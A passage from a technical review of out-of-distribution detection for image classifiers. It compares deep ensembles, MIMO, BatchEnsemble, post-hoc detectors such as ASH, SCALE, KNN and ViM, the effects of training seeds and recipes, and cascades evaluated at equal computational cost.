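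MIMO scored 0.1 points above the ordinary network on near-OOD images, which is too little to count as an improvement, and 1.6 points below it on far-OOD images. Its uncertainty estimates were better than the ordinary network's at identifying misclassified ImageNet images. With an error rate of 5% allowed and the most uncertain images left unlabelled, MIMO could label 65.7% of the images, compared with 64.2% for the ordinary network and 67.6% for the ensemble.

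*Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025) adds three methods to this comparison. One, a LoRA ensemble, gives each member a small learned correction to shared weights. The paper's accuracies for the four methods above are identical to those of Lafage and colleagues, so it probably uses the same networks and does not confirm their results independently. The table shows the average AUROC (%) over the OOD sets for networks trained on ImageNet and on CIFAR-100.

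| Method | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 84.40 | 85.46 |
| Deep ensemble | 85.48 | 86.08 |
| BatchEnsemble | 84.34 | 86.27 |
| LoRA ensemble | 84.24 | 85.77 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 83.70 | 84.74 |
| MIMO | 83.63 | 88.08 |
| Packed-Ensemble | 83.26 | 86.99 |

On ImageNet, none of the five methods that need less compute than a deep ensemble did better than the ordinary network. On CIFAR-100, four of them did, and MIMO beat the deep ensemble by 2.0 points. This may be because a transformer has spare capacity with 100 classes but not with 1,000, so dividing it among several members hurts performance more on ImageNet. MIMO also did well in some UIMNET tests, which had only 266 known classes.

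### Whether BatchEnsemble's members differ

BatchEnsemble's AUROC on ImageNet was within 0.1 points of the ordinary network's, as one would expect if its members were nearly identical. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* examined the members directly, but only on CIFAR-10 and MNIST.

In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the researchers trained ResNet-18 networks with five seeds and used SVHN's images of house numbers as OOD images. They measured disagreement by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which equals mutual information when the average weights all members equally. The AUROC column includes 95% confidence intervals.

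| Method | Accuracy | AUROC on SVHN | Disagreement, CIFAR-10 | Disagreement, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 94.1% | 89.3% ± 2.4 | – | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.6% | 88.4% ± 0.9 | 0.022 | 0.122 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 92.4% ± 1.1 | 0.037 | 0.277 |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 88.8% ± 2.0 | 0.002 | 0.010 |

On the house-number images, the deep ensemble's members disagreed about 28 times as much as BatchEnsemble's, and BatchEnsemble detected these images no better than an ordinary network. Monte Carlo dropout produced far more disagreement than BatchEnsemble but a similar AUROC, so disagreement alone does not ensure better detection.

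The MNIST experiment used a small three-layer network with four members. BatchEnsemble's members almost always predicted the same class, even for shifted and OOD images, and their weights pointed in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity of about 1). The members of a deep ensemble differed clearly in both their predictions and the directions of their weights.

The paper also proves that BatchEnsemble can reach only a vanishingly small part of the weight combinations available to separate networks. In any block of two rows and two columns of a weight matrix, three of the ratios between two members' corresponding weights determine the fourth. But the members can still behave differently. For example, if some of a member's scaling factors were zero, it would not use the corresponding features. In the experiments, training did not produce such differences in these networks.

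BatchEnsemble might do better with larger networks. Wen and colleagues, who introduced the method, reported stronger results with wider and deeper networks that they trained for 250 to 375 epochs, compared with 75 in the CIFAR-10 experiment. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* attributes the difference largely to scale and leaves tests on transformers to future work.

### How temperature scaling changes a ranking

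Temperature scaling never changes an image's predicted class, but it can change which of two images has the higher top probability. Let $T$ be the constant that divides the logits, and $d_j$ the gap between the largest logit and the logit of class $j$. The top probability is then

$$p_{\max}(T) = \frac{1}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{-d_j / T}}$$

At low temperatures, the sum depends mostly on the closest rival class. At high temperatures, distant classes matter too.

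Suppose a classifier has 11 classes. For image A, the second-largest logit is 1 below the largest, and the other nine are 10 below the largest. For image B, the other ten logits are all 4 below the largest.

| Temperature | Top probability, A | Top probability, B | Entropy, A | Entropy, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.997 | 0.365 | 0.030 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.845 | 0.585 | 0.787 |
| 2 | 0.600 | 0.425 | 0.875 | 2.006 |

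MSP ranks image A as more likely to be OOD than image B at temperatures of 0.5 and 1, but the ranking is reversed at 2. With entropy, the ranking reverses between 0.5 and 1. If A is ID and B is OOD, a higher temperature corrects the ranking.

Something similar happens in segmentation, where a network classifies every pixel. *Dense open-set recognition with synthetic outliers generated by Real NVP* (2020) found that pixels on the border between two objects have two dominant logits, like image A, and that MSP often wrongly flags them as outliers. The outliers that MSP misses do not follow this pattern. Raising the temperature lowers the top probability more when the remaining logits are similar to one another, which helps to separate these outliers from the border pixels.

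The analysis of ODIN in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* explains why high temperatures can help on whole images. For large $T$, a series expansion gives

$$\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{-d_j/T} \approx K \left(1 - \frac{U_1}{T} + \frac{U_2}{2T^2}\right)$$

where $U_1$ is the average gap and $U_2$ the average squared gap. ID images tend to have a larger $U_1$, which raises their top probability. But among images with similar $U_1$, ID images tend to have a much larger $U_2$, which lowers it. As $T$ grows, the unhelpful $U_2$ term shrinks faster than the $U_1$ term. Once it is negligible, raising the temperature further has no effect on the ranking.

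High temperatures do not help every task. *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026) found that a temperature of about 15 lowered the AUROC for separating correct from wrong predictions from 0.841 to 0.789.

Lafage and colleagues used temperature scaling for calibration, but it made detection worse for both the ordinary network and the ensemble. The table gives AUROC in percent.

| Method | Near, original | Near, scaled | Far, original | Far, scaled |
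|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 77.96 | 77.72 | 90.75 | 90.44 |
| Deep ensemble | 78.76 | 77.99 | 92.05 | 91.18 |

The ensemble lost more than the ordinary network, so its lead shrank from 1.3 to 0.7 points on far-OOD images and from 0.8 to 0.3 on near-OOD images. Ensembling would therefore help much less in a comparison between calibrated models.

The paper does not give the temperatures, but the ensemble's was probably below 1. Averaging probabilities cannot raise the mean top probability above the members' average, yet the ensemble was 1.5 points more accurate than the ordinary network. If the members were well calibrated, as the ordinary network's calibration error of 0.01 suggests, the ensemble was underconfident. Correcting this requires a temperature below 1, whereas ODIN benefited from raising the temperature.

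It is also unclear whether the team scaled the members' logits before averaging or adjusted the averaged prediction. Torch-Uncertainty's published code does not allow temperature scaling for ensembles, so the team must have used different code for that row. For single networks, the published code evaluates classification and calibration with the scaled logits but computes detection scores from the original logits. Users can do the same with an ensemble to calibrate its confidences without affecting detection.

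### Building an ensemble from a finished network

Packed-Ensembles, MIMO and BatchEnsemble require special training. *Perturb and Correct* (Quint, 2026) instead makes an ensemble from a single trained network, such as a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet. It creates each member by randomly changing one layer, then correcting the next so that the network's behaviour on in-distribution images stays nearly the same.

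In the ImageNet experiment, Quint changed the first of two linear layers in the transformer's last feed-forward block. Let $u(x)$ be the original input to the second layer, with weights $W_2$ and bias $b_2$, and let $\tilde u(x)$ be the input after the random change. The correction finds new weights $W$ and a new bias $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_{x} \lVert W \tilde u(x) + b - (W_2 u(x) + b_2) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W - W_2 \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert b - b_2 \rVert^2$$

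over 32,768 training images. The last two terms keep the new layer close to the old one. The calculation needs no labels or OOD images.

A small example shows why the members can still disagree on OOD images. Suppose two features are equal on every training image, and the original output is the first feature, so the weights are 1 and 0. A random change then doubles the first feature. The weights closest to the original ones that restore the output on training images are 0.6 and −0.2. An image with features (1, 1) still gets an output of 1, since $0.6 \times 2 - 0.2 \times 1 = 1$. An image with features (1, 3) had an output of 1 before but now gets 0.6. Another random change would lead to a different value for this second image, so members that agree on the first image would disagree on it.

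The table gives AUROC in percent for the same near-OOD and far-OOD sets as in OpenOOD. The perturbed ensembles have 20 members.

| Method | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| MSP, original network | 73.52 | 86.04 |
| Random changes without correction | 72.53 | 84.40 |
| Random changes with correction | 76.49 | 87.89 |
| Mahalanobis distance, original network | 78.82 | 92.55 |

The correction raised AUROC by 4.0 points on near-OOD images and 3.5 on far-OOD images. The improvement over the original network is harder to interpret, because the ensemble was scored with entropy after temperature scaling and the original network with MSP. Xia and Bouganis found that switching from MSP to entropy raised a single network's mean AUROC by 1.5 points, so part of this improvement may come from the change of score. Quint used only ID images to set the size of the random changes, by limiting the loss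 of accuracy, but developed this rule after an initial study that included OOD results.

The ImageNet experiment did not include a deep ensemble. On CIFAR-10, 50 corrected members had an AUROC about 0.5 points higher than a deep ensemble of five networks on both near-OOD and far-OOD images, but their accuracy was lower (95.6% compared with 96.6%). Rankings from CIFAR-10 transfer weakly to ImageNet, so it is risky to expect the same result there.

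The method adds little computation when applied to a late layer, because the members share all earlier layers. The ImageNet ensemble took less than five minutes to build and processed 98.4 images per second, compared with 100.4 for the original network. It needed about 510 MiB of storage, whereas 20 separate transformers would need 6.6 GiB.

Even so, the Mahalanobis distance, using only the original network, detected OOD images better. Quint traced this to the features varying more in some directions than in others. The Mahalanobis distance had a near-OOD AUROC of 81.8% when it used only the 96 directions in which ID features vary least, compared with 68.3% for the 96 in which they vary most. The random changes mostly affected the high-variance directions, so the members could agree on an image even if its features were unusual in a low-variance direction.

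The starting network also matters. The ordinary ViT-B/16 of Lafage and colleagues had a higher AUROC than Quint's original network with MSP, by 4.4 points on near-OOD images and 4.7 points on far-OOD images, although its accuracy was slightly lower. If Lafage and colleagues also used MSP, the difference between these two networks of the same architecture was more than three times the gain from the deep ensemble of three.

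## Post-hoc detectors and the variation between training runs

Post-hoc detectors such as the Mahalanobis distance need only a trained network, so anyone with a published ImageNet classifier can use them. The best ones detect OOD images far better than MSP does. But most published results come from a single training run, and a detector's performance can depend on the random seed and the training recipe. We also can't tell from a test on one network whether an ensemble with the same detector would do better.

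### Activation shaping, nearest neighbours and ViM

Activation shaping changes a network's features (its activations) before the last layer turns them into logits, then scores the image by energy. In SCALE, one such method, each image gets a threshold $t$ that a fixed share of its activations, such as 85%, fall below. With activations $a_1, \dots, a_n$, which are never negative in a ResNet, SCALE computes

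$$r = \frac{\sum_j a_j}{\sum_{j:\, a_j \ge t} a_j}, \qquad a_j' = e^{r} a_j$$

The ratio $r$ is 1 if only the strongest features are active and grows as weaker features contribute more. If the last layer has no bias terms, multiplying the features by $e^r$ also multiplies the logits by $e^r$. Images with widely spread activations therefore have lower energy.

Suppose a network has four features, and the first two are above the threshold. A familiar image has activations of 5, 4, 3 and 3, and an unfamiliar one has 5, 4, 0 and 0. If the last layer uses only the first two features, both images might get the logits 3, 0 and 0, and therefore the same energy, −3.10. SCALE multiplies the familiar image's logits by 5.29 and the unfamiliar image's by 2.72. The energies become −15.88 and −8.16, which correctly marks the unfamiliar image as more likely to be out-of-distribution. This works only if familiar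 images have activations spread more widely across features than unfamiliar images do.

ASH, an earlier method, also sets activations below the threshold to zero. One variant, ASH-S, multiplies the rest by the same factor as SCALE.

The nearest-neighbour detector, KNN, compares an image with individual training images. It first divides each feature vector by its length, so that only the direction matters. If $\tilde z$ is the resulting vector for a new image and $\tilde z_{(k)}$ is that of its $k$-th nearest training image, the score is

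$$U_{\text{KNN}} = \lVert \tilde z - \tilde z_{(k)} \rVert$$

For example, training features of (6, 8) and (8, 6) become (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). With $k = 1$, a new image with features (3, 4) has a score of 0, while one with features (5, 0) has a score of 0.63. Unlike DDU, KNN does not assume that each class's features follow a Gaussian distribution, but it has to store the features of all 1.28 million training images, which for ResNet-50 means 2.6 billion numbers.

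ViM, the method of Wang and colleagues, combines features with logits. It starts from the Residual score $\rho$, which measures how far the features depart from the training data's main directions of variation. ViM multiplies the residual by a constant $\alpha$, which brings it to the scale of the largest logits, and treats the result as the logit of an extra class. The score is the softmax probability of that class:

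$$U_{\text{ViM}} = \frac{e^{\alpha\rho}}{e^{\alpha\rho} + \sum_{k} e^{f_k}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha\rho + E)}}$$

ViM therefore ranks images by $\alpha\rho + E$, where $E$ is the energy. Suppose a familiar image has an energy of −10 and a residual of 2, while an unfamiliar one has an energy of −12 and a residual of 6. Energy alone ranks the unfamiliar image as more familiar, because its energy is lower. With $\alpha = 2$, the sums are −6 and 0, so ViM ranks the images correctly.

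### Detector results for one ResNet-50

*OpenOOD v1.5* reports ImageNet results for 19 post-hoc detectors on the same publicly available ResNet-50. The table gives AUROC in percent for six of them. ReAct, another form of activation shaping, clips very high activations.

| Detector | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.02 | 85.23 |
| Energy | 75.89 | 89.47 |
| KNN | 71.10 | 90.18 |
| ViM | 72.08 | 92.68 |
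| ReAct | 77.38 | 93.67 |
| ASH | 78.17 | 95.74 |

ASH had the highest AUROC of all 19 detectors in both groups. It beat MSP by 10.5 percentage points on far-OOD images but by only 2.2 on near-OOD images. KNN and ViM also beat MSP on far-OOD images, but scored 4 to 5 points lower than MSP on near-OOD images.

These rankings change with the network and dataset. On ResNet-18 networks trained on 200 ImageNet classes, MSP had a higher near-OOD AUROC than ASH (83.3% compared with 82.4%). With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, KNN reached 90.6% on near-OOD images and ASH only 75.3%. ASH and ReAct also performed much worse with vision transformers than with ResNet-50.

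The benchmark's results table does not include a deep ensemble. The MDSEns entry combines Mahalanobis distances from several layers of one network, despite having "ensemble" in its name.

A high score in this table is therefore not evidence that a single model outperforms an ensemble. ASH's far-OOD AUROC of 95.7% is higher than the 92.1% that Lafage and colleagues reported for an ensemble of three vision transformers on the same group of test sets. But their ensemble probably used MSP, and its members had a different architecture and training. A fair comparison would test one ResNet-50 with ASH against several ResNet-50s with ASH. Xia and Bouganis found that averaging over five networks improved the energy score, and it might also improve ASH, which computes an energy score as its last step.

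### Five training runs with the same recipe

Fang and colleagues trained five ResNet-50s and five DenseNet-121s on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, changing only the random seed. Accuracy barely varied, ranging from 74.7% to 74.9% for the ResNets and from 74.3% to 74.5% for the DenseNets. They then tested six detectors on iNaturalist, Textures and two sets of scene photographs, SUN and Places. Two of the detectors are new here:

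- GradNorm measures the size of the gradients in the last layer when the prediction is compared with equal probabilities for all classes.
- RankFeat removes the strongest component of the features and then computes the energy.

The table gives FPR@95 in percent, averaged over the four test sets. For single networks, it shows the mean of the five runs, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

| Detector | One ResNet-50 | Four ResNet-50s | One DenseNet-121 | Four DenseNet-121s |
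|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 67.1 (66.1–68.2) | 63.7 | 67.0 (65.4–67.7) | 63.9 |
| ODIN | 58.4 (57.2–59.2) | 53.6 | 57.2 (55.1–58.8) | 52.8 |
| Energy | 57.9 (56.7–58.9) | 52.7 | 56.2 (54.2–57.6) | 50.7 |
| GradNorm | 63.4 (59.7–66.8) | 58.9 | 71.7 (69.3–74.5) | 67.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 83.2 (80.3–86.1) | 83.8 | 78.4 (75.3–82.1) | 71.8 |
| RankFeat | 79.9 (72.5–88.6) | 62.2 | 55.4 (43.1–70.2) | 37.7 |

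The three scores based on logits (MSP, ODIN and energy) varied by two to four points between runs, while RankFeat varied by 16 points on ResNet-50 and 27 on DenseNet-121. The differences were even larger on individual test sets. On iNaturalist, RankFeat wrongly accepted 46.6% of the images with one DenseNet and 84.7% with another, although the two networks were almost equally accurate.

Fang and colleagues attribute this to training, which teaches all the networks to have a low loss on ImageNet images but doesn't determine how they respond to other images. Networks that perform equally well on ID data can therefore behave very differently on OOD data.

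This variation can reverse the ranking of two detectors. The next table compares energy and RankFeat on the five DenseNets, using the same average FPR@95.

| Run | Energy | RankFeat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.6 | 66.3 |
| 2 | 54.2 | 44.2 |
| 3 | 55.4 | 53.4 |
| 4 | 56.6 | 70.2 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 43.1 |

A researcher who had trained only the fourth network would have concluded that energy was better than RankFeat by almost 14 points, while one who had trained only the fifth would have found RankFeat better by 14. Similar reversals occurred with ResNet-50. On iNaturalist, GradNorm beat energy by 4.3 points in the third run and lost to it by 3.6 in the fifth.

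This casts doubt on RankFeat's poor result in *OpenOOD v1.5*, where its AUROC on a single ResNet-50 was close to chance in both groups. RankFeat's AUROC on iNaturalist ranged from 46.8% to 72.2% across Fang and colleagues' five ResNet-50s, so the benchmark may have used a network on which RankFeat performs poorly.

The ImageNet experiments did not include ASH, SCALE, KNN or ViM. The best available evidence on how much ASH, KNN and ViM vary comes from the 200-class version of OpenOOD, which used three ResNet-18s. The AUROCs of these three detectors had standard deviations of at most 0.3 points, compared with 3.9 for RankFeat on far-OOD images. ASH's lead of 10.5 points over MSP is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. Its near-OOD lead over ReAct is only 0.8 points and could be due to chance, since ReAct's near-OOD standard deviation was 1.0 in the 200-class test.

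### What ensembling adds to each detector

Fang and colleagues' table compares ensembles with single networks that use the same detector, which the OpenOOD table does not do. The MSP, ODIN and energy ensembles average logits before scoring, and the RankFeat ensemble does the same after removing the strongest component in each network. The Mahalanobis ensemble averages the members' features.

Ensembles of four networks lowered FPR@95 by 3 to 6 points relative to the single-network mean for MSP, ODIN, energy and GradNorm, and by about 18 points for RankFeat. In 11 of the 12 combinations of detector and architecture, the ensemble also beat the best of the five single runs. Keeping only the best network would therefore not have given the same benefit, even if the user had known which one it was.

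Ensembling also changed how the detectors compared. On a single DenseNet, RankFeat and energy had nearly the same average FPR@95, but with four DenseNets, RankFeat's was 13 points lower. A detector that varies a lot between training runs can be a good choice for an ensemble even if it is a poor one for a single network.

The exception was the Mahalanobis distance on ResNet-50, where four networks did slightly worse than one. Averaging features is riskier than averaging logits because the same feature can represent different things in separately trained networks. The 17th feature might respond to fur in one network and to wheels in another, whereas the 17th logit always stands for the same class. Averaging features for KNN also had mixed results on CIFAR-10. With eight ResNet-18s instead of one, the share of wrongly accepted images fell from 42.6% to 35.2% on Textures but rose from 40.1% to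 57.4% on LSUN, a set of scene photographs.

Fang and colleagues drew the ensembles at random from the five available networks and averaged the results of three draws. Any two ensembles of four networks share at least three, so the small differences between draws underestimate how much independently trained ensembles would vary.

They also trained three T2T-ViT-14 networks, a type of vision transformer. On these, energy did worse than MSP, unlike on the convolutional networks. One transformer with MSP had an average FPR@95 of 60.4%, and an ensemble of two with energy had 60.3%. Switching from energy to MSP therefore lowered FPR@95 about as much as adding a second network.

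The paper's mathematical argument for ensembling has little bearing on these results because it concerns the accuracy of linear classifiers under distribution shift, not detection. It also assumes that the members' weights all point in nearly the same direction, whereas the experiments suggest that ensembling helps because the networks differ.

### Several detectors on one network

The word "ensemble" can also refer to a combination of detectors. Rakotoarivony (2025), in *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, applied several detectors to the same network and merged their scores. The method, MME, has three main parts:

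- the energy after SCALE
- ViM after VRA, a form of activation shaping that clips high activations and suppresses low ones
- the distance from the image's features to the nearest class average

MME also checks whether the logits and the nearest class average indicate the same class, and rates the image as more familiar if they do. In a ViT-B/16, the two agreed on 90% of ImageNet images but only 43% to 66% of images in four OOD sets. A user can measure this kind of disagreement with a single network.

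The table gives averages over iNaturalist, Textures, SUN and Places, in percent. BiT here is a version of ResNet-101.

| Detector | BiT, AUROC | BiT, FPR@95 | ViT-B/16, AUROC | ViT-B/16, FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 82.19 | 73.14 | 88.62 | 46.14 |
| Energy | 83.84 | 70.72 | 93.28 | 29.13 |
| ViM | 89.87 | 46.36 | 93.68 | 28.15 |
| ASH-S | 92.94 | 33.19 | 61.38 | 93.76 |
| SCALE | 92.81 | 35.94 | 93.75 | 27.67 |
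| MME | 94.10 | 27.57 | 94.28 | 26.14 |

MME had the best average on both networks. On BiT, its FPR@95 was 5.6 points lower than that of ASH-S, the best single detector. On the transformer, it beat the best single detector, VRA with energy, by only 1.0 point, a difference that another training run could easily change.

ASH-S was the best single detector on BiT but was close to random guessing on the transformer, while SCALE did well on both. The two methods use the same scaling factor, so ASH-S probably failed on the transformer because it also sets most activations to zero. A transformer's features can be negative, and these negative values may carry information that ASH-S deletes.

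In Rakotoarivony's chart of results on BiT, the maximum logit did well on near-OOD images but poorly on far-OOD images, and the Mahalanobis distance did poorly on near-OOD images. ASH-S and SCALE did well on both, and MME did best on both.

These comparisons include no deep ensemble. MME keeps the network fixed and varies the score, so it can correct the weaknesses of a particular score but not feature collapse. In a deep ensemble, a second network trained from another seed might still separate images that the first network maps to similar features. The two approaches could be combined by running MME on several networks and averaging the results.

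Rakotoarivony also proves that, under certain assumptions, multiplying scores does not reduce the difference between their average values on ID and OOD images. This does not guarantee a higher AUROC, which depends only on how the scores rank the images.

### How the training recipe changes the ranking

Networks with the same architecture can also differ in their training recipe, which includes the loss, the length of training and any changes to the training images. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet with different recipes. The OOD images came from eight sources in four categories: near-OOD, far-OOD, "extreme" (handwritten digits and pictures of clothing) and synthetic images. The team chose any adjustable detector settings separately for each network.

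The table shows the average AUROC over all detectors and categories for five of the networks. AugMix blends several altered versions of one image, and CutMix pastes part of one image into another. Adversarial training trains the network on images with small changes designed to fool it.

| Recipe | Accuracy (%) | Average AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.90 | 88.90 |
| AugMix | 77.63 | 89.72 |
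| Mixup | 77.55 | 84.13 |
| CutMix | 78.62 | 79.65 |
| Strong adversarial training | 54.55 | 70.62 |

CutMix produced the most accurate of these five networks, but its average AUROC was 9 points lower than with ordinary training. Among all networks no more accurate than the standard ResNet-50 (76.2%), better classifiers tended to be better detectors, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Among more accurate networks, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.08.

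The recipes also affected the detectors differently. Krumpl and colleagues measured this with an analysis of variance, which divides the variation in AUROC among its possible causes. The category of OOD images accounted for 34% of the variation. The interaction between recipe and detector accounted for 21%, far more than either recipe or detector alone. An interaction means that the best detector depends on the recipe. Suppose detector A scores 90% with one recipe and 80% with another, while detector B scores 80% and 90%. Both detectors average 85%, and so do both recipes, so the differences in score come entirely from how detectors and recipes are paired.

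ASH, SCALE and ReAct each performed best, or nearly best, on the standard ResNet-50, which researchers usually use to develop such methods. According to Krumpl and colleagues, training recipes such as Mixup and CutMix leave fewer features active. In the earlier example, SCALE separated the two images because the familiar one had four active features and the unfamiliar one had two. If training leaves the familiar image with only the same two active features, SCALE multiplies both sets of logits by the same factor and no longer helps to separate the images.

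Even so, SCALE had the best average rank over all 56 networks, 5.15 out of 21. Gram, which detects unusual relationships between features in many layers, had an average rank of 6.54 but was more consistent. Its high rank is surprising because it came only 16th of 19 on both near-OOD and far-OOD images in *OpenOOD v1.5*. Krumpl and colleagues used a different implementation, which follows the original method more closely, and a detector's rank can depend on the code as well as the network. Half of their categories also contain images very unlike ordinary photographs, which may suit Gram.

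A training recipe that lowers accuracy hurts MSP more than KNN because MSP tends to flag misclassified ID images as OOD. When Krumpl and colleagues compared OOD images only with correctly classified ID images, MSP had an AUROC of 90.7% and KNN 89.1%. With misclassified ID images instead, MSP's AUROC fell to 67.7% and KNN's to 84.0%.

*OpenOOD v1.5* also found that the training recipe matters, though it tested fewer recipes. AugMix raised ASH's near-OOD AUROC from 78.2% to 82.2%, but MSP's only from 76.0% to 77.5%. With PixMix, which mixes training images with complex patterns, ReAct overtook ASH on near-OOD images by 0.2 points. Each result comes from one network, so a gap that small could be due to the random seed.

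Krumpl and colleagues did not test deep ensembles. The members of an ordinary deep ensemble share one training recipe, so averaging them reduces the effect of the seed but probably not the effect of the recipe. If CutMix makes every member's features unsuitable for SCALE, adding more members trained with CutMix is unlikely to solve the problem.

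## Comparing at equal cost, and what a detection score leaves out

A deep ensemble usually detects OOD images better than one of its members does using the same detection score. But a user could use the same resources for something else, such as a larger network or a detector that stores training features. The best choice depends on which resource is scarce and what the user needs the detector for.

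### Four kinds of cost

Developers pay for training once. Memory holds the weights and any other stored data. Average computation per image determines the running cost. Worst-case delay is the longest any one image can take, which matters for a robot that has to react quickly.

An ensemble of $M$ networks multiplies the first three costs by $M$, and the delay too unless its members run in parallel. A cascade saves computation by running the first network on every image and the others only on some. If a share $q_m$ of the images reaches network $m$, the average computation, in units of one network, is

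$$C = 1 + \sum_{m=2}^{M} q_m$$

A cascade of two networks that sends 20% of images to the second needs 1.2 times the compute of a single network on average. Developers still have to train and store both networks, and an image that reaches the second one takes twice as long as one that doesn't.

The table gives rough estimates of the computing resources that methods based on ResNet-50 need, relative to one network. The estimates assume that networks run one after another, that delay is proportional to computation, and that KNN compares each image with all 1.28 million training images.

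| Method | Training | Memory | Average computation | Worst-case delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network with energy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ensemble of five | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Cascade of two, 20% passed on | 2 | 2 | 1.2 | 2 |
| DDU | 1 | About 80 | About 2 | About 2 |
| KNN | 1 | About 100 | About 1.6 | About 1.6 |

A fair comparison for DDU is thus with a single network at equal training compute, an ensemble of two at equal inference compute, or an ensemble of about 80 at equal memory. Suppose DDU has an AUROC of 87%, and ensembles of one, two and 80 networks have 84%, 86% and 88%. DDU then scores higher than the first two and lower than the third, so whether it does better depends on which resource is held equal.

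A time limit per image can also rule out a method that is fast on average. If each image must be processed within 1.5 units of time, the cascade is too slow, even though it averages only 1.2 units.

### Running a second network only near the threshold

Earlier cascades stopped as soon as the networks run so far were confident about an image's class. Xia adapted the idea to detection, where the only decision is whether to accept or flag the image. If the first score is far from the threshold, a second network is unlikely to change that decision. The procedure for two networks is:

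1. Choose a threshold for the first network on ID validation images, for example one that accepts 95% of them.
2. Draw a window around it that extends ten percentiles of the ID scores to each side.
3. Run the first network on a new image, and keep its score if the score lies outside the window.
4. Otherwise, run the second network and average the two scores.
5. Compare the resulting score with a final threshold, set on validation images that went through the same steps.

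Suppose the detector uses energy, both thresholds are −8 and the window runs from −9 to −7. After running one network, the detector accepts an image with an energy of −12 and flags one with −3. An image with −8.4 is inside the window, so it goes to the second network. If that network gives −6.8, the average is −7.6, which is above the threshold, and the detector flags the image.

The older rule has a single cut-off and passes on every image that scores above it. To include the images near the detection threshold, it must also pass on those with very high scores, which the detector would flag anyway.

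Xia tested the window on five sizes each of EfficientNet and MobileNet-V2, two families of convolutional networks that need little computation. Each ensemble had two networks of the same family and size, trained on ImageNet with different seeds. The OOD images came from OpenImage-O and iNaturalist, and half of the test images were OOD.

Adding a second network of the same size reliably lowered the share of wrongly accepted OOD images. Making a single network larger did not, and for EfficientNet on iNaturalist it sometimes did not help at all. Abe and colleagues compared ensembles with larger networks only on known classes, which left open whether a larger network that matches an ensemble's accuracy also matches its detection of new classes. These results suggest that it may not. However, they cover only two OOD sets and one score, and another score might benefit more from a larger network.

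The cascades were better than or competitive with larger single networks in most tests, but some were slower than expected. With EfficientNet-B2 and OpenImage-O, about half of all images reached the second network. At most 15% of ID images could reach it, because only 5% have scores above a threshold that accepts 95% of them. With equal numbers of ID and OOD images, about 85% of the OOD images must therefore have reached it. Average computation rose to about 1.5 units.

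Xia addresses this by setting the window using the scores of incoming images, which requires no labels. With this change, the cascades matched or beat larger single networks in every test. The slowdown is also smaller when OOD images are rare. If they made up 1% of the inputs, the original window would pass on only about 16% of images.

### How much computation a cascade saves

The OOD results appear only in graphs, so the clearest figures come from selective classification, in which the classifier leaves its most uncertain images unlabelled. At an allowed error rate of 5%, a cascade of two EfficientNet-B2 networks labelled about as many images as one EfficientNet-B4, using less than 30% of the computation. The cascade sent about 20% of images to the second network, so even the hardest images, which need both, would take less than half of B4's computation.

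Xia also measured speed with ResNet-50. The second column gives the share of images each method could label at a 5% error rate.

| Method | Images labelled | Operations per image (billions) | Images per second, GPU | Average delay, CPU (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 54.2% | 4.09 | 826 | 39.7 |
| Ensemble of two | 57.5% | 8.18 | 439 | 84.2 |
| Cascade of two | 57.0% | 4.91 | 687 | 50.6 |
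| Packed-Ensemble of four | 53.7% | 9.29 | 335 | 67.6 |

The cascade kept about 85% of the ensemble's gain while using 20% more computation than one network. Its average delay rose by 27%, but an image that needs both networks takes about 84 milliseconds. The Packed-Ensemble used more computation than the ordinary ensemble and labelled fewer images than one network, which is consistent with its weak results with a vision transformer.

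A cascade behaves like an ensemble only near the chosen threshold, because elsewhere its scores come from one network. AUROC covers all thresholds, so it is unsuitable for a cascade with a fixed window. A user who switches from accepting 95% of ID images to 80% must also move the window. Both networks must use the same type of score, because energy and MSP have different scales.

Shifted inputs are a problem for early exits in general. In *Beyond Greedy Exits*, Bajpai and Hanawal (2025) note that exit thresholds fixed on validation data are not robust to shift, and propose adjusting them during use. In *SQUAD*, Gambella, Pittorino and colleagues (2026) instead use a method that stops when enough ensemble members agree. It reduced delay by up to 70.6% compared with ordinary ensembles, but they report its benefits for classification accuracy, not OOD detection.

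### Whether detection measures epistemic uncertainty

Mucsányi and colleagues, among others, used OOD detection to test estimates of epistemic uncertainty. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that the two are different tasks with different ideal scores. For OOD detection, the ideal score is the likelihood ratio

$$s^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{OOD}}(x)}{p_{\text{ID}}(x)}$$

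At any given false-alarm rate (the share of ID images that the detector flags), no score catches more OOD images than the likelihood ratio, which compares how likely an image is under the OOD and ID distributions. This ratio does not depend on how well a network predicts the label.

Common measures of epistemic uncertainty estimate the regret, which is how much worse the network's prediction is than the best possible one. Let $p$ be the true label probabilities for an image and $q$ the network's prediction. The expected log loss has two parts:

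$$-\sum_{k} p_k \log q_k = \underbrace{H(p)}_{\text{unavoidable}} + \underbrace{\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}_{\text{regret}}$$

If an ambiguous image has true probabilities of (0.5, 0.5) and the network predicts them exactly, the regret is zero, although the entropy is 0.69. If the true probabilities are (0.9, 0.1) and the network predicts (0.55, 0.45), the regret is 0.29. For an exact Bayesian model, mutual information equals the expected regret. More training data can reduce the regret but does not change the likelihood ratio.

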